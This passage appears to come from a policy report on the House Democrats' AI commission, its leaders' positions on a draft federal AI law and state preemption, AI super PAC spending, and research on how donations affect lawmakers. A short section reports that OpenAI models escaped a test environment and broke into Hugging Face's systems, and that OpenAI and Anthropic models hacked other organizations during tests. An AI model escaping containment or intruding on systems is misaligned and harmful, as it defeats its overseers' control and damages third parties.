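Gottheimer said the trip had clarified what "a strong, smart federal AI framework" should look like. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, which had endorsed Gottheimer a few weeks earlier, has called for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". The wording is strikingly similar, but most politicians could use it, and it leaves open what the law should require. In the same announcement, Foushee said she wanted policies that put people, labor and human rights "ahead of corporate interests."

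### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, so the commission's leaders had to take a position on an actual text. Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments on the 269-page draft from the industry, researchers and the public before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would have written some existing federal AI programs into law and overridden state AI laws for three years.

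The draft would have preempted only state laws on the development of AI models. According to a summary, it would not have affected laws about how people use or deploy AI, laws that apply to everyone, or the right to sue under common law. A state could still have regulated an employer's use of AI to screen job applicants, for example. But it would probably have had to suspend safety rules, such as those in New York's RAISE Act, for the companies that build the most powerful models.

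Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, rejected the draft the same day. In a joint statement, they wrote that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it "as it currently stands." They added that many of the labor, industry, academic and civil society groups they had consulted agreed that it could not be the basis for a productive dialogue.

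In their statement of three short paragraphs, the co-chairs did not criticize any particular provision or mention preemption, though the Labor Caucus had asked them three months earlier for a clear position on it. Their wording suggests that they found the draft too weak, but it would also have let them support a revised version that kept preemption.

Lofgren and Pallone did not sign the statement. Five days later, Lieu said it "only speaks for itself" and did not represent party leaders or House Democrats as a whole, Roll Call reported. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said a bill needed agreement among members and outside groups first.

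Lieu was clearer about state laws in a July 15 interview with The Hill (*Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). He said it seemed "a little dangerous to have a ceiling rather than a floor", since nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years. He said a ceiling would need a very strong federal standard and some way to account for how quickly the technology changes. He also praised Obernolte and Trahan for writing the draft. So he opposed this version of preemption but would consider one with a stricter federal standard.

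That is close to the position of the Public First network, which opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that Brad Carson led before he co-founded the network's nonprofit, opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework to replace state rules. The draft would have given it part of that for three years by preempting the kind of state law it had attacked Alex Bores for writing. The co-chairs' decision therefore fit Public First's general aims better than Leading the Future's.

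The network's ads for Foushee and about Gottheimer could have influenced the decision, but the two could also have signed the statement for the same reasons as Lieu, who had received no known help from either network. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the draft's preemption, and Democrats had been listening to both long before Public First existed.

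Gottheimer's signature comes closest to a change of position after support arrived. According to the Revolving Door Project, he had said in late 2025 that House Democrats could accept preemption with suitable carve-outs. The June draft had carve-outs, and he rejected it. If he shifted, he moved toward what Public First had asked for in its ad and away from what Leading the Future wanted, even though Leading the Future had endorsed him in between. However, he may have had different carve-outs in mind in 2025, and the June statement does not commit him to opposing preemption.

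The co-chairs also risked very little by rejecting the draft. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader who schedules votes, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its Republican chairman for an AI bill, rather than to Obernolte. Without Scalise's support, the draft had little chance of reaching the floor, whatever the commission thought. A vote on a bill that could pass would be a much better test of the co-chairs' independence.

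### The framework

In June, Lieu said that "by the end of the year" the commission would have a framework to propose to Jeffries for use if Democrats controlled the House. As of December 5, no published framework had turned up. The commission may still meet the deadline, and it could do so without anyone outside the party seeing the framework, because Lieu promised it to Jeffries and not to the public.

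The wait is long compared with that for the earlier bipartisan task force, which issued 85 recommendations in December 2024, according to a news summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ted Lieu's office. A Democratic commission has an easier job in one way, since it doesn't need Republican agreement. But a party also has an incentive to delay choices that would divide its members before an election.

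Jeffries has said the framework will be "aggressive" but has said little about its contents. When he announced the commission, he gave it two general goals, that American AI companies continue to thrive and that Congress stop "bad actors" from using the technology to hurt people. The five leaders' launch statements, published by Zoe Lofgren's office, and their later remarks give a little more detail.

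| Leader | What they have asked for | Overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu | "Sensible guardrails" against significant harm, along with innovation and competitiveness | Prefers a federal floor that states can exceed |
| Foushee | "Clear, enforceable rules of the road" that protect privacy, civil rights and jobs | Rejected the June draft |
| Gottheimer | Guardrails that protect Americans while the US leads in AI jobs and innovation | Open to it with carve-outs, as of late 2025; rejected the June draft |
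| Lofgren | "Responsible regulations" that also foster innovation | Said in 2024 that the federal government should handle AI risk |
| Pallone | Legislation that learns from the states and protects privacy and safety | Against "blanket moratoriums" on state rules |

Either super PAC network could endorse almost everything in the middle column. The exception may be Foushee's word "enforceable", which none of the others used at the launch. She made her statement more than two months before Jobs and Democracy PAC began spending on her primary, so it is a small sign that she already leaned toward the binding rules that PAC's network wants, although it is too vague to show which rules she had in mind.

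Lieu has gone further in his own bills. In the summer, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, from Lieu's office. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, also from his office, Lieu argues that the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards because "we are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions".

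The bill is a better guide to Lieu's thinking than the launch statements because it would set specific requirements for companies. It would apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. But it is his bill, not the commission's, and no one has said whether the framework will include it.

### From September to the new Congress

The Lever's article appeared in a week when House Democrats were pressing for action on AI. ABC News broadcast Jeffries's call for urgent action on Sunday, September 13. On Wednesday, 107 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, asking him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that Lieu led the letter with Trahan, Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides. Johnson signaled on Wednesday that the recess would go ahead. Jeffries and his two senior deputies repeated the demand on Thursday, the day Truthout republished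 The Lever's article.

About half of House Democrats signed the letter. It was also a good campaign message, since they could blame Johnson for the recess without agreeing on a bill. Leading the Future had endorsed Liccardo and other Democrats in the spring, and he was now telling reporters that people needed "action, not vacation." The endorsement hadn't kept him quiet, but it might not have been meant to, because Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass an AI law, preferably one that limits the states.

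A smaller letter that Wednesday is more informative about the commission. Ten members from both parties urged House leaders to act on AI, and the signers included Lieu, Foushee and both sponsors of the June draft, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. They said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, which the House could take up immediately. Gottheimer did not sign, but his absence doesn't mean much because only ten members did.

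Obernolte and Trahan had by then introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies that build the most powerful AI systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. Trahan's office says a broad coalition of AI safety organizations and industry groups supports it. The bill's short description does not mention state laws.

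The commission's leaders have been cautious about bills of this kind. According to an undated item on Lieu's website, a key House Democrat who was helping to develop the party's AI framework called for a committee to consider a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models, "even as he has held off on endorsing it." The Democrat is presumably Lieu, and the bill may be the FRONTIER Act. Holding off would be reasonable for someone still negotiating a party position, but it also left Trahan, who was not one of the five, with the most developed proposal of any House Democrat.

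Some of the activity came through the House AI Caucus, a separate group of members interested in the technology that includes Lieu, Trahan, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. At a press conference on September 16, all four said that voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough. Lieu's public position is therefore stricter than any that Leading the Future has been willing to state.

In October, Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The companies could have refused a request from the minority party. Refusing became riskier after the November 3 election, because Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027.

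Democrats described their plans in a Reuters story published three days after the election, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). They intend to protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centers, require independent testing of advanced AI, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, named energy costs as a priority. Trahan's deputy chief of staff said she will pursue the testing and liability bills. Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, spoke of "responsible regulations".

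The story does not mention the commission, and no announcement of a new role for it has been found. Its original job was to prepare policy for a possible Democratic majority, and members have begun to announce that policy in their own names. Lofgren's influence will come mainly from chairing a committee, if she gets to chair one. The Center for American Progress proposed in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that the House and Senate create a joint committee on the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Such a committee would have official standing in Congress, which the commission lacks, and could easily become more influential.

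Jeffries has more say over AI policy than when he set up the commission. House Democrats nominated him for speaker on November 18 by 251 votes to 11. Five days later he promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and of the Commerce Department, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the promise in its list of planned inquiries. The promise shows that he is willing to confront a very large AI company, but it concerns business conduct and alleged corruption, so it is little evidence of what safety rules he would support.

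Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, could also veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year. He said a crisis could also produce enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

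### The program built by a Jeffries staffer

The Washington Sun's report on Caucus Pulse, the staffer's AI program, came out the day after Jeffries's nomination. The Sun had found the code in a public online repository. The program used paid access to X to collect posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists, and processed 114,647 posts in about six weeks, according to Mesa's summary of the Sun's report. It tracked factions among House Democrats, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries and recorded which members defended him.

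The program's September memo recommended hearings over a bill and treated Anthropic's donations as a reason for Jeffries to say less. His office denied that he knew of the program or used its material. Spokesperson Christie Stephenson called the program a "short-lived experiment" that the staffer had carried out in a personal capacity, without official resources, and said the office was handling the matter internally. The House allows staff to use AI for official work, and the office has spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025.

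No one has produced evidence against the denial, and Jeffries's conduct is more consistent with the denial than with the memo's advice. He pressed Johnson for votes on AI safeguards and later dismissed Trump's voluntary safety pact with AI companies as "entirely unenforceable." If his office had been following the advice, it would probably have kept the discussion to oversight.

The advice was ordinary. At a dinner in May, an Axios writer asked Senator Ed Markey what Democrats would do differently on AI if they won Congress, "even just something small", and he said they would hold hearings. Hearings let a party look active before it has agreed on a policy, so Democrats could have chosen them without thinking about donors. The part about Anthropic's donations is harder to dismiss. A program trained on a huge amount of human writing produced the idea that a politician should be careful around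 a donor. This shows that the assumption is common, but not whether Jeffries shares it.

Mesa also reports that Truthout compared Jeffries's warnings about AI with donations from technology executives, including $150,000 from people at Anduril, a military technology company, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir. These donations deserve at least as much attention as the money that went to Lieu, Lofgren and Pallone, because Jeffries chose the commission's leaders, will receive their framework and, as speaker, can keep a bill from reaching a vote.

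### Pressure from labor, progressives and voters

Progressives in Congress, like donors, were trying to influence the plan. In November 2025, before the commission existed, a supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted to oppose adding preemption to the annual defense bill. The caucus argued that state laws were the only protection Americans had against harms such as mistaken facial recognition and chatbots that encouraged suicidal teenagers. Foushee belongs to the caucus, so a framework that overrode state laws would put her at odds with most of its members.

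Progressives have since asked for far more than the commission's leaders have. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers nationwide until AI safeguards are in place. In June, Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company, hold seats on its board, and have the power to block harmful decisions. Trump also said he was interested in giving the public a stake in the companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) expresses concern about that sort of overlap, contrasting an alliance of progressives and populist Republicans with a coalition of "pragmatic" members of both parties who would speed up the adoption of AI.

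Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus, has focused on company executives. In August, he and 18 other Democrats asked Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, and Common Dreams reported that they wanted the testimony under oath. In the letter, which Casar's office published, they said that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations during tests. They named Anthropic even though it supports stricter rules and has donated to the nonprofit behind the ads for Foushee.

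Polls gave these members a strong argument. The Labor Caucus cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent favored AI rules even if they slowed the technology down, and a Marist poll in which two-thirds expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In a Quinnipiac survey, 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI screening health care claims, and 64 percent with AI screening job applications. Later, in June 2026, Johns Hopkins University research found that nearly 80 percent supported guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy. An October Reuters poll found that most voters wanted new federal rules and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

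The Pew Research Center found in June that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The share was 56 percent among Democrats and about half among Republicans. A Democratic framework that looked soft on the industry would therefore be unpopular with both parties' voters, and slightly more so with Democrats.

It is less clear how much AI affected the election. Axios wrote in August that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the link between data centers and electricity bills. On Election Day, NBC News asked voters how much AI and data centers had mattered in their choice for Congress. Nearly a quarter called them crucial and another third called them a major factor, and these voters favored Democrats by 64 percent to 34 percent. The question combined two issues, and Democrats may have been more likely to call them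 important because their candidates had campaigned on them. Three in four voters did not want a data center in their community.

The polls make it easier for the commission to recommend strict rules than weak ones, whatever its leaders' donors want. They are less useful on preemption. A voter who wants the government to regulate AI may be happy with a strong federal law that replaces state rules, or may want both federal and state rules. Most of the surveys Democrats have been citing didn't include a question about this.

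## What research finds about money and lawmakers' decisions

Until the commission publishes its framework, nobody can compare its proposals with what its leaders' supporters wanted. Research on other lawmakers and industries is the next best guide. Political scientists have good evidence that donors get better meetings, little evidence that ordinary contributions change votes, and some newer evidence that very large donors affect what legislators work on. They have struggled to confirm the Campaign Legal Center's broader claim that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for".

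The main difficulty in measuring the effect of money on votes is that donors often pick members who already agree with them, which can make their money look more effective than it is. But if a donor spends only on members whose support is in doubt and wins them over, those members may vote just like the allies who got nothing, and the money will look useless. Researchers therefore look for differences in money, or in what lawmakers know about it, that are unrelated to how friendly the lawmakers already were.

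### Meetings

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, reported an experiment conducted during a campaign by CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted House members to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns. A third of the offices, chosen at random, got an email that called these people donors. The rest got the same email with the word "constituents" instead.

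| Most senior person the office offered | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting but a large difference to who came. Eight of the 64 offices contacted on behalf of donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 contacted on behalf of constituents. These numbers are small, but if the label had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain, since chance would produce it about 7 percent of the time.

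The email never said that the donors had given to the member they wanted to meet. Offices may have hoped for future contributions, or they may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Either way, a few words in an email changed how officials spent their time. A donor who writes large checks and knows the member personally would presumably get more access.

The study couldn't measure any effect on votes because the House didn't vote on the bill. Nine members cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions among offices that had heard about donors and offices that hadn't. Some of the nine had never replied to the emails. Kalla and Broockman conclude that there were too few cosponsorships to learn much about how contributions affect legislation.

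According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, access gives interest groups a chance to influence how members draft bills and revise them in committee. Staff time is also limited, so meeting with donors leaves less time for other people.

In another experiment, reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had greater access. But the law governs how officials handle records requests, whereas a congressional office can choose whom to meet, so the House experiment is the closer match for the commission.

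The CREDO study probably overstates how much money helps the largest AI companies get meetings. CREDO's visitors were a dozen people the staff had likely never heard of, while OpenAI and Anthropic could get a meeting about AI policy with almost any member of Congress without paying for an ad. Money would make more difference to a smaller company or an investor with no public profile.

### Votes

Most research on contributions has looked at roll-call votes, because Congress publishes them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions. In about three out of four tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with less support for the donor's position.

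They then ran their own test on House members from 1978 to 1994, using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. The Chamber rates members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way on 12 to 20 bills in each two-year Congress. In a simple comparison that allowed for party and the politics of the district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score about 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from labor unions' PACs with a score about 6 points lower. Belonging to the other party made a difference of more than 30 points.

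This comparison can't rule out that corporate PACs were choosing members who already favored business, so Ansolabehere and colleagues compared each member only with that member's own record in other years. If the money was changing votes, a member's scores should have risen when the member received more of it. The estimated effect of $60,000 fell to about a tenth of a point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They concluded that votes depend almost entirely on members' own beliefs, their party and their voters.

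Because the method removes everything about a member that stays the same, it would miss any loyalty to a donor who gives the same amount every cycle. An average over a dozen or more bills could also hide a favor on one of them. Some of the narrower studies in the review did find consistent effects. A 2002 study of banking votes, for example, found significant effects in all six of its tests. An industry may have more influence on a technical question that few voters follow than on business policy in general.

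These results are also of little use for judging the effect of sums as large as the one spent on Foushee. Jobs and Democracy PAC's $1.62 million is 27 times the $60,000 in the example, before adjusting for inflation. If the effect grew in proportion, the simple comparison would predict a change of more than 50 points on the Chamber's scale, and the comparison within members about 3. Neither figure is a believable forecast, and the data include no spending comparable to a super PAC campaign that might have saved a member's seat.

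### What donors seek and what they gain

If contributions bought valuable favors, a company should be worth more after a politician it funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), which they summarized for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They examined stock prices, which respond quickly to news, across nearly 3,000 companies and 19,000 elections.

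The three researchers looked at very close races in which a company had funded only one of the candidates. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because successful companies tend to back winners. The outcome of a very close race is nearly random, so the companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble those that backed narrow losers. The two groups' stocks performed almost identically after the election. The data rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value from having one more funded candidate in office.

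The study is good evidence that contributions don't greatly change a typical company's value, but even a gain within that limit could far exceed the contributions. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), an article on an earlier draft of the study, gives the median company's value as about $1 billion and its contributions as $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of 0.3 percent would be $3 million.

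Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and found a much larger effect. After close special elections, companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their stock market value. Even the low end is more than five times the maximum in the larger study. Special elections happen at unusual times, which makes it easier to separate their effects from other political news, but there are few of them. The estimate from 19,000 elections is a better guide to the typical seat.

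Neither study covers the people most likely to matter here. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight that a powerful committee chair who is nearly certain to win never appears in a sample of close races. Pallone is in that position. The researchers tried to fill the gap with betting odds from 119 Senate races and again found no effect, but that result provides little evidence about a safe House seat. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded stock when the Campaign Legal Center published its study in September, so the same test wasn't possible for them.

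Donors behave as if powerful members are worth paying for. In *Money in Exile*, Powell and Grimmer (2016) studied House members who were forced off committees because their party had lost many seats and, with them, some of its committee places. These members' views hadn't changed, so a donor who simply agreed with them had no reason to stop giving.

Industries that the committee oversaw cut their contributions to the displaced members and redirected the money to new committee members from the other party. Partisan groups gave the displaced members more, presumably to help them keep their seats. Powell and Grimmer conclude that business donors want immediate access and favor. The donors' behavior shows what they expect to get, but their expectations could be wrong.

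The change of majority in January 2027 will allow the same test of AI donors. Republicans will lose seats on the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others. If AI donors stop giving to the Republicans who have to leave and start giving to the Democrats who replace them, they probably want access. So far the AI super PACs don't fit this pattern well, since they spent nothing on Pallone or Lofgren. But Powell and Grimmer studied ordinary contributions rather than super PAC spending.

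### Very large donors since 2010

Much of this research concerns capped contributions, not the unlimited sums that go to super PACs. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) reports that super PACs raised $93 million in the 2009–2010 cycle and $1.6 billion in 2017–2018. The top 1 percent of donors supplied 7.4 percent of political money before the 2010 rulings and 22.7 percent by 2018.

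Babenko and colleagues compared legislators' votes with a large national survey that asked people how they would vote on the same bills. After 2010, legislators' agreement with people in the top three income brackets rose by 2.1 percentage points, and their agreement with people in the bottom three fell by 4.2 points. The shift occurred in both parties and was larger among legislators who got more of their money from the biggest donors.

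Much else changed in American politics after 2010, and big donors may have favored legislators who were already moving toward the views of the wealthy. To account for this, the researchers identified 338 of the very largest donors who died between 2004 and 2018. When such a donor dies, a legislator loses money for a reason unrelated to the legislator's opinions. The link between big donors and votes still appeared in this test, and the researchers call it "plausibly causal".

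Their finding is the strongest evidence here that unlimited money affects votes, but it is hard to apply to AI. The survey's top income bracket starts at $150,000, so it measures the opinions of well-off households, which may differ from those of billionaires. The effect was also more than twice as large on taxes and spending as on other subjects. The researchers' explanation is that wealthy people tend to agree about economic policy, but those who funded the AI super PACs disagree about AI. Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei paid for opposing campaigns, so a legislator who wanted to please rich donors would have to choose between them.

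A second study of donor deaths, *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the commission's work because it examines the bills members sponsor as well as their votes. It covers the top 1,000 donors in each House election cycle from 2008 to 2018, 278 of whom died. Candidates who lost a top donor became 2.8 percentage points less likely to win a later election. Those who did win voted with their party more often and sponsored bills on a narrower range of subjects. This suggests that the donors had been adding their own concerns to the members' work.

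While a top donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. After the donor died, roughly three quarters of those legislators stopped. Some of them would have stopped anyway, because members change what they sponsor from one Congress to the next. The finding about elections was checked better. Battaglini and colleagues also looked at donors who lived in a candidate's state or shared the candidate's economic interests but had never given to that candidate. Those donors' deaths had no detectable effect on the candidate's election results.

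The size of a donor's own contributions didn't explain the effects, which were stronger for prominent donors. Those donors' deaths also changed how much other people gave and which social events the politician was invited to. If influence depends on relationships like these, the filings on the five leaders could leave out much of it, and a super PAC with no personal ties to a candidate may have less influence than its ad budget suggests. Nobody has reported a close relationship between Foushee and the people who funded Jobs and Democracy PAC.

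### Spending as a threat

Economists have long wondered why there is so little money in politics if it buys so much. A standard example is the American sugar industry, for which federal price supports and import barriers were worth over $1 billion in 1998, while its PACs and other donors contributed $2.8 million over two years. Ansolabehere and colleagues think contributions are small because they achieve little, and that most donors give for the same sort of reasons people give to charity.

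Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that an interest group can offer a politician money for supporting its policy and can also threaten to fund the politician's opponent. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so it never appears in the records.

Suppose a super PAC has $2 million to spend on a race, and $1 million of advertising moves the result by one percentage point. The super PAC wants a member to support a bill that would annoy some voters. The member cares only about winning.

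| Offer | Effect of ads if the member agrees | Effect of ads if the member refuses | Largest loss of votes the member would accept | Super PAC spends if the member agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +2 points | 0 | 2 points | $2 million |
| Threat only | 0 | −2 points | 2 points | $0 |
| Both | +2 points | −2 points | 4 points | $2 million |

In general, the member agrees when *c* ≤ *r* + *t*, where *c* is the number of points the member would lose with voters over the bill, *r* is the number the reward would add and *t* is the number the threatened ads would take away. A threat to take away a point works as well as a reward that adds one, but the super PAC spends nothing on the threat if the member gives in. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a $2,000 contribution with a $10,000 threat has the same effect as a $12,000 contribution alone.

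A group can also use the same money to threaten many politicians at once. Sugar industry PACs had $800,000 in reserve after the 1998 election. If the winner of each of the 435 House races had feared facing all of it, the threats would have totaled $348 million, which is an upper limit. The industry could have spent the reserve only once, so if many members had refused its demands together, most would have gone unpunished. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for about two campaigns the size of its $8.2 million effort against Bores.

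Chamon and Kaplan tested some of their model's predictions on House elections from 1984 to 1990. The model predicts that groups without party loyalty never fund both candidates in a race, while older theories predict that they split their money evenly in the closest races. In those races, only about 7 percent of the money from such groups was part of an overlapping gift to both candidates. The groups also gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close races, an average of about $182,000 in 2010 dollars compared with $133,000.

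These results are stronger evidence against the older theories than they are evidence that donors make threats. A company that just wanted access would also give to safe winners and would have little reason to fund their opponents. Chamon and Kaplan have only anecdotes about the threats themselves, such as the tobacco industry's move away from Democrats. Tobacco PACs gave Democrats 49 percent of their contributions in 1990 and 21 percent in 1998, after the party had supported laws and lawsuits against the industry. The PACs could have been punishing Democrats or just looking for friendlier politicians.

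The theory predicts that the 2010 court rulings gave interest groups more influence by making larger threats possible, even if some groups now spend less. Lieu's and Pallone's empty records therefore don't rule out that AI money affected them, but they aren't evidence of a threat either, because a member who quietly gave in and a member nobody approached would look the same in the filings. To tell the two cases apart, a reporter would need other evidence, such as an unexplained change of position or an account from someone on the member's staff.

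Chamon and Kaplan's model leaves out primaries and rival groups with their own money, both of which are features of the AI fight. They acknowledge that interest groups often punish incumbents in primaries, where the AI networks spent most of their money. If Leading the Future threatens a member with $2 million of ads and the Public First network credibly promises $2 million in the member's defense, the threat has no force. Brad Carson's promise that no official who backs AI safeguards will stand alone works the same way. In the main test so far, Bores got far more support from one network than opposition from the other but still lost.

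Members may therefore have more freedom where the two networks disagree, as they do on preemption. A member who backed a national moratorium on data centers might face attacks with no wealthy defender, because donors to both networks have reason to oppose it.

### Fairshake and the crypto bills

The threat follows the recent example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose structure Leading the Future copied. According to Sledge, Fairshake built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry on regulation, while giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties. It spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and who lost his race.

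In July 2025 the House passed the GENIUS Act, which set up federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. The crypto industry wanted the law, and 102 Democrats voted for it. President Trump signed it the next day. AI investors might understandably have looked at this and decided to try the same thing.

House votes on a different crypto question make the sequence less impressive. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for FIT21, an industry-backed bill on how federal agencies should divide responsibility for crypto markets. In July 2025, 78 voted for its successor, the CLARITY Act. Fairshake spent most of its 2024 money between those votes, and the Democratic total rose by seven, so most of the party's support for the industry on this question existed before that spending.

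Fear of Fairshake's spending could still have contributed to the first vote. Members had seen it spend about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter in California's Senate primary in March 2024, two months before the House took up FIT21. The two bills also weren't identical, and some of the members voting were different.

Elections could have produced the result without changing any sitting member's mind. Weigel (2025) notes in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Republicans thanked Fairshake for helping to beat Democrats in 2024. Republicans then controlled both chambers and the president supported the industry, so crypto bills had a much easier path than before. Fairshake helped cause that only if its ads decided close races, and Brown might have lost anyway because Ohio had moved steadily toward Republicans.

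Supporting crypto also carried little political risk. Weigel points out that only a small minority of Americans own it, so most voters had little reason to care how their representative voted. In the model, *c* was close to zero, so even a small reward or threat could have been enough to win a politician's support. Supporting the AI industry is much riskier, because voters worry about their jobs, children and electricity bills. According to a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area.

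The same spokesman, Josh Vlasto, has worked for both super PACs, and Weigel found their electoral plans closely aligned. The first attack on Bores seemed to help him. He was far behind in a crowded field when Leading the Future targeted him, and he welcomed the attention. If attacks from an unpopular industry attract voters to its target, the threat is weaker than the ad budget suggests, and a politician might want to be attacked. Bores eventually lost, though, which weakens this argument.

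Weigel also recalls an earlier Senate vote on preventing states from regulating AI, which every Democrat and all but one Republican opposed. Leading the Future didn't exist at the time, so the vote didn't test the effect of its money, but it showed new AI donors that a lopsided result on crypto wouldn't automatically be repeated on AI.

### Drafting a party plan in private

Research on roll-call votes is the least useful for judging the commission. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that party and voters constrain members, but they can do so only if they know what a member has done. Votes are public, but hardly anyone can see who asked for an exemption in a draft or who removed a paragraph on liability before Jeffries read it. A finding that contributions rarely change public votes is therefore weak evidence that they don't affect private drafting.

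The public will have a say later, because a framework is only useful to Jeffries if House Democrats will vote for the resulting bills, and those votes will be public. A plan that openly favors the industry is therefore unlikely. Leaving out a rule would carry less political risk, because voters rarely punish a party for a rule it never proposed.

Privacy is a problem for donors too. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the interest group can see what each politician supports and reward or punish them for it. If the framework stays private, a super PAC won't know which of the five resisted its ideas or whom to punish, unless lobbyists or staff tell it. Members who want credit for a private favor also have to convince the donor that they did it. Such arrangements depend on trust, so the personal relationships in Battaglini and colleagues' study may be a better guide than the amount a super PAC spent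 on ads.

The research on access applies best to the commission, because much of the commission's work so far has been deciding whom to listen to. The Labor Caucus was worried enough about those choices to ask for labor representatives on every panel. If a donor's support led to a few extra meetings, the co-chairs might hear a technical suggestion that they found sensible and that nobody else had made. They could accept it in good faith and truthfully say that contributions hadn't influenced them.

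No study can show whether money influenced these five lawmakers' decisions. The research measures averages over hundreds of legislators, and an average near zero can include a few who respond strongly to money. Only one of the five, Foushee, had a super PAC campaign behind her, so there is no group to average. Comparing her with Lieu, who also rejected the June draft, would still involve only two people.

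A better test would compare records of the co-chairs' meetings with successive drafts of the framework to see whose suggestions got in and when. Outsiders can't demand the records or the drafts, because the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress.
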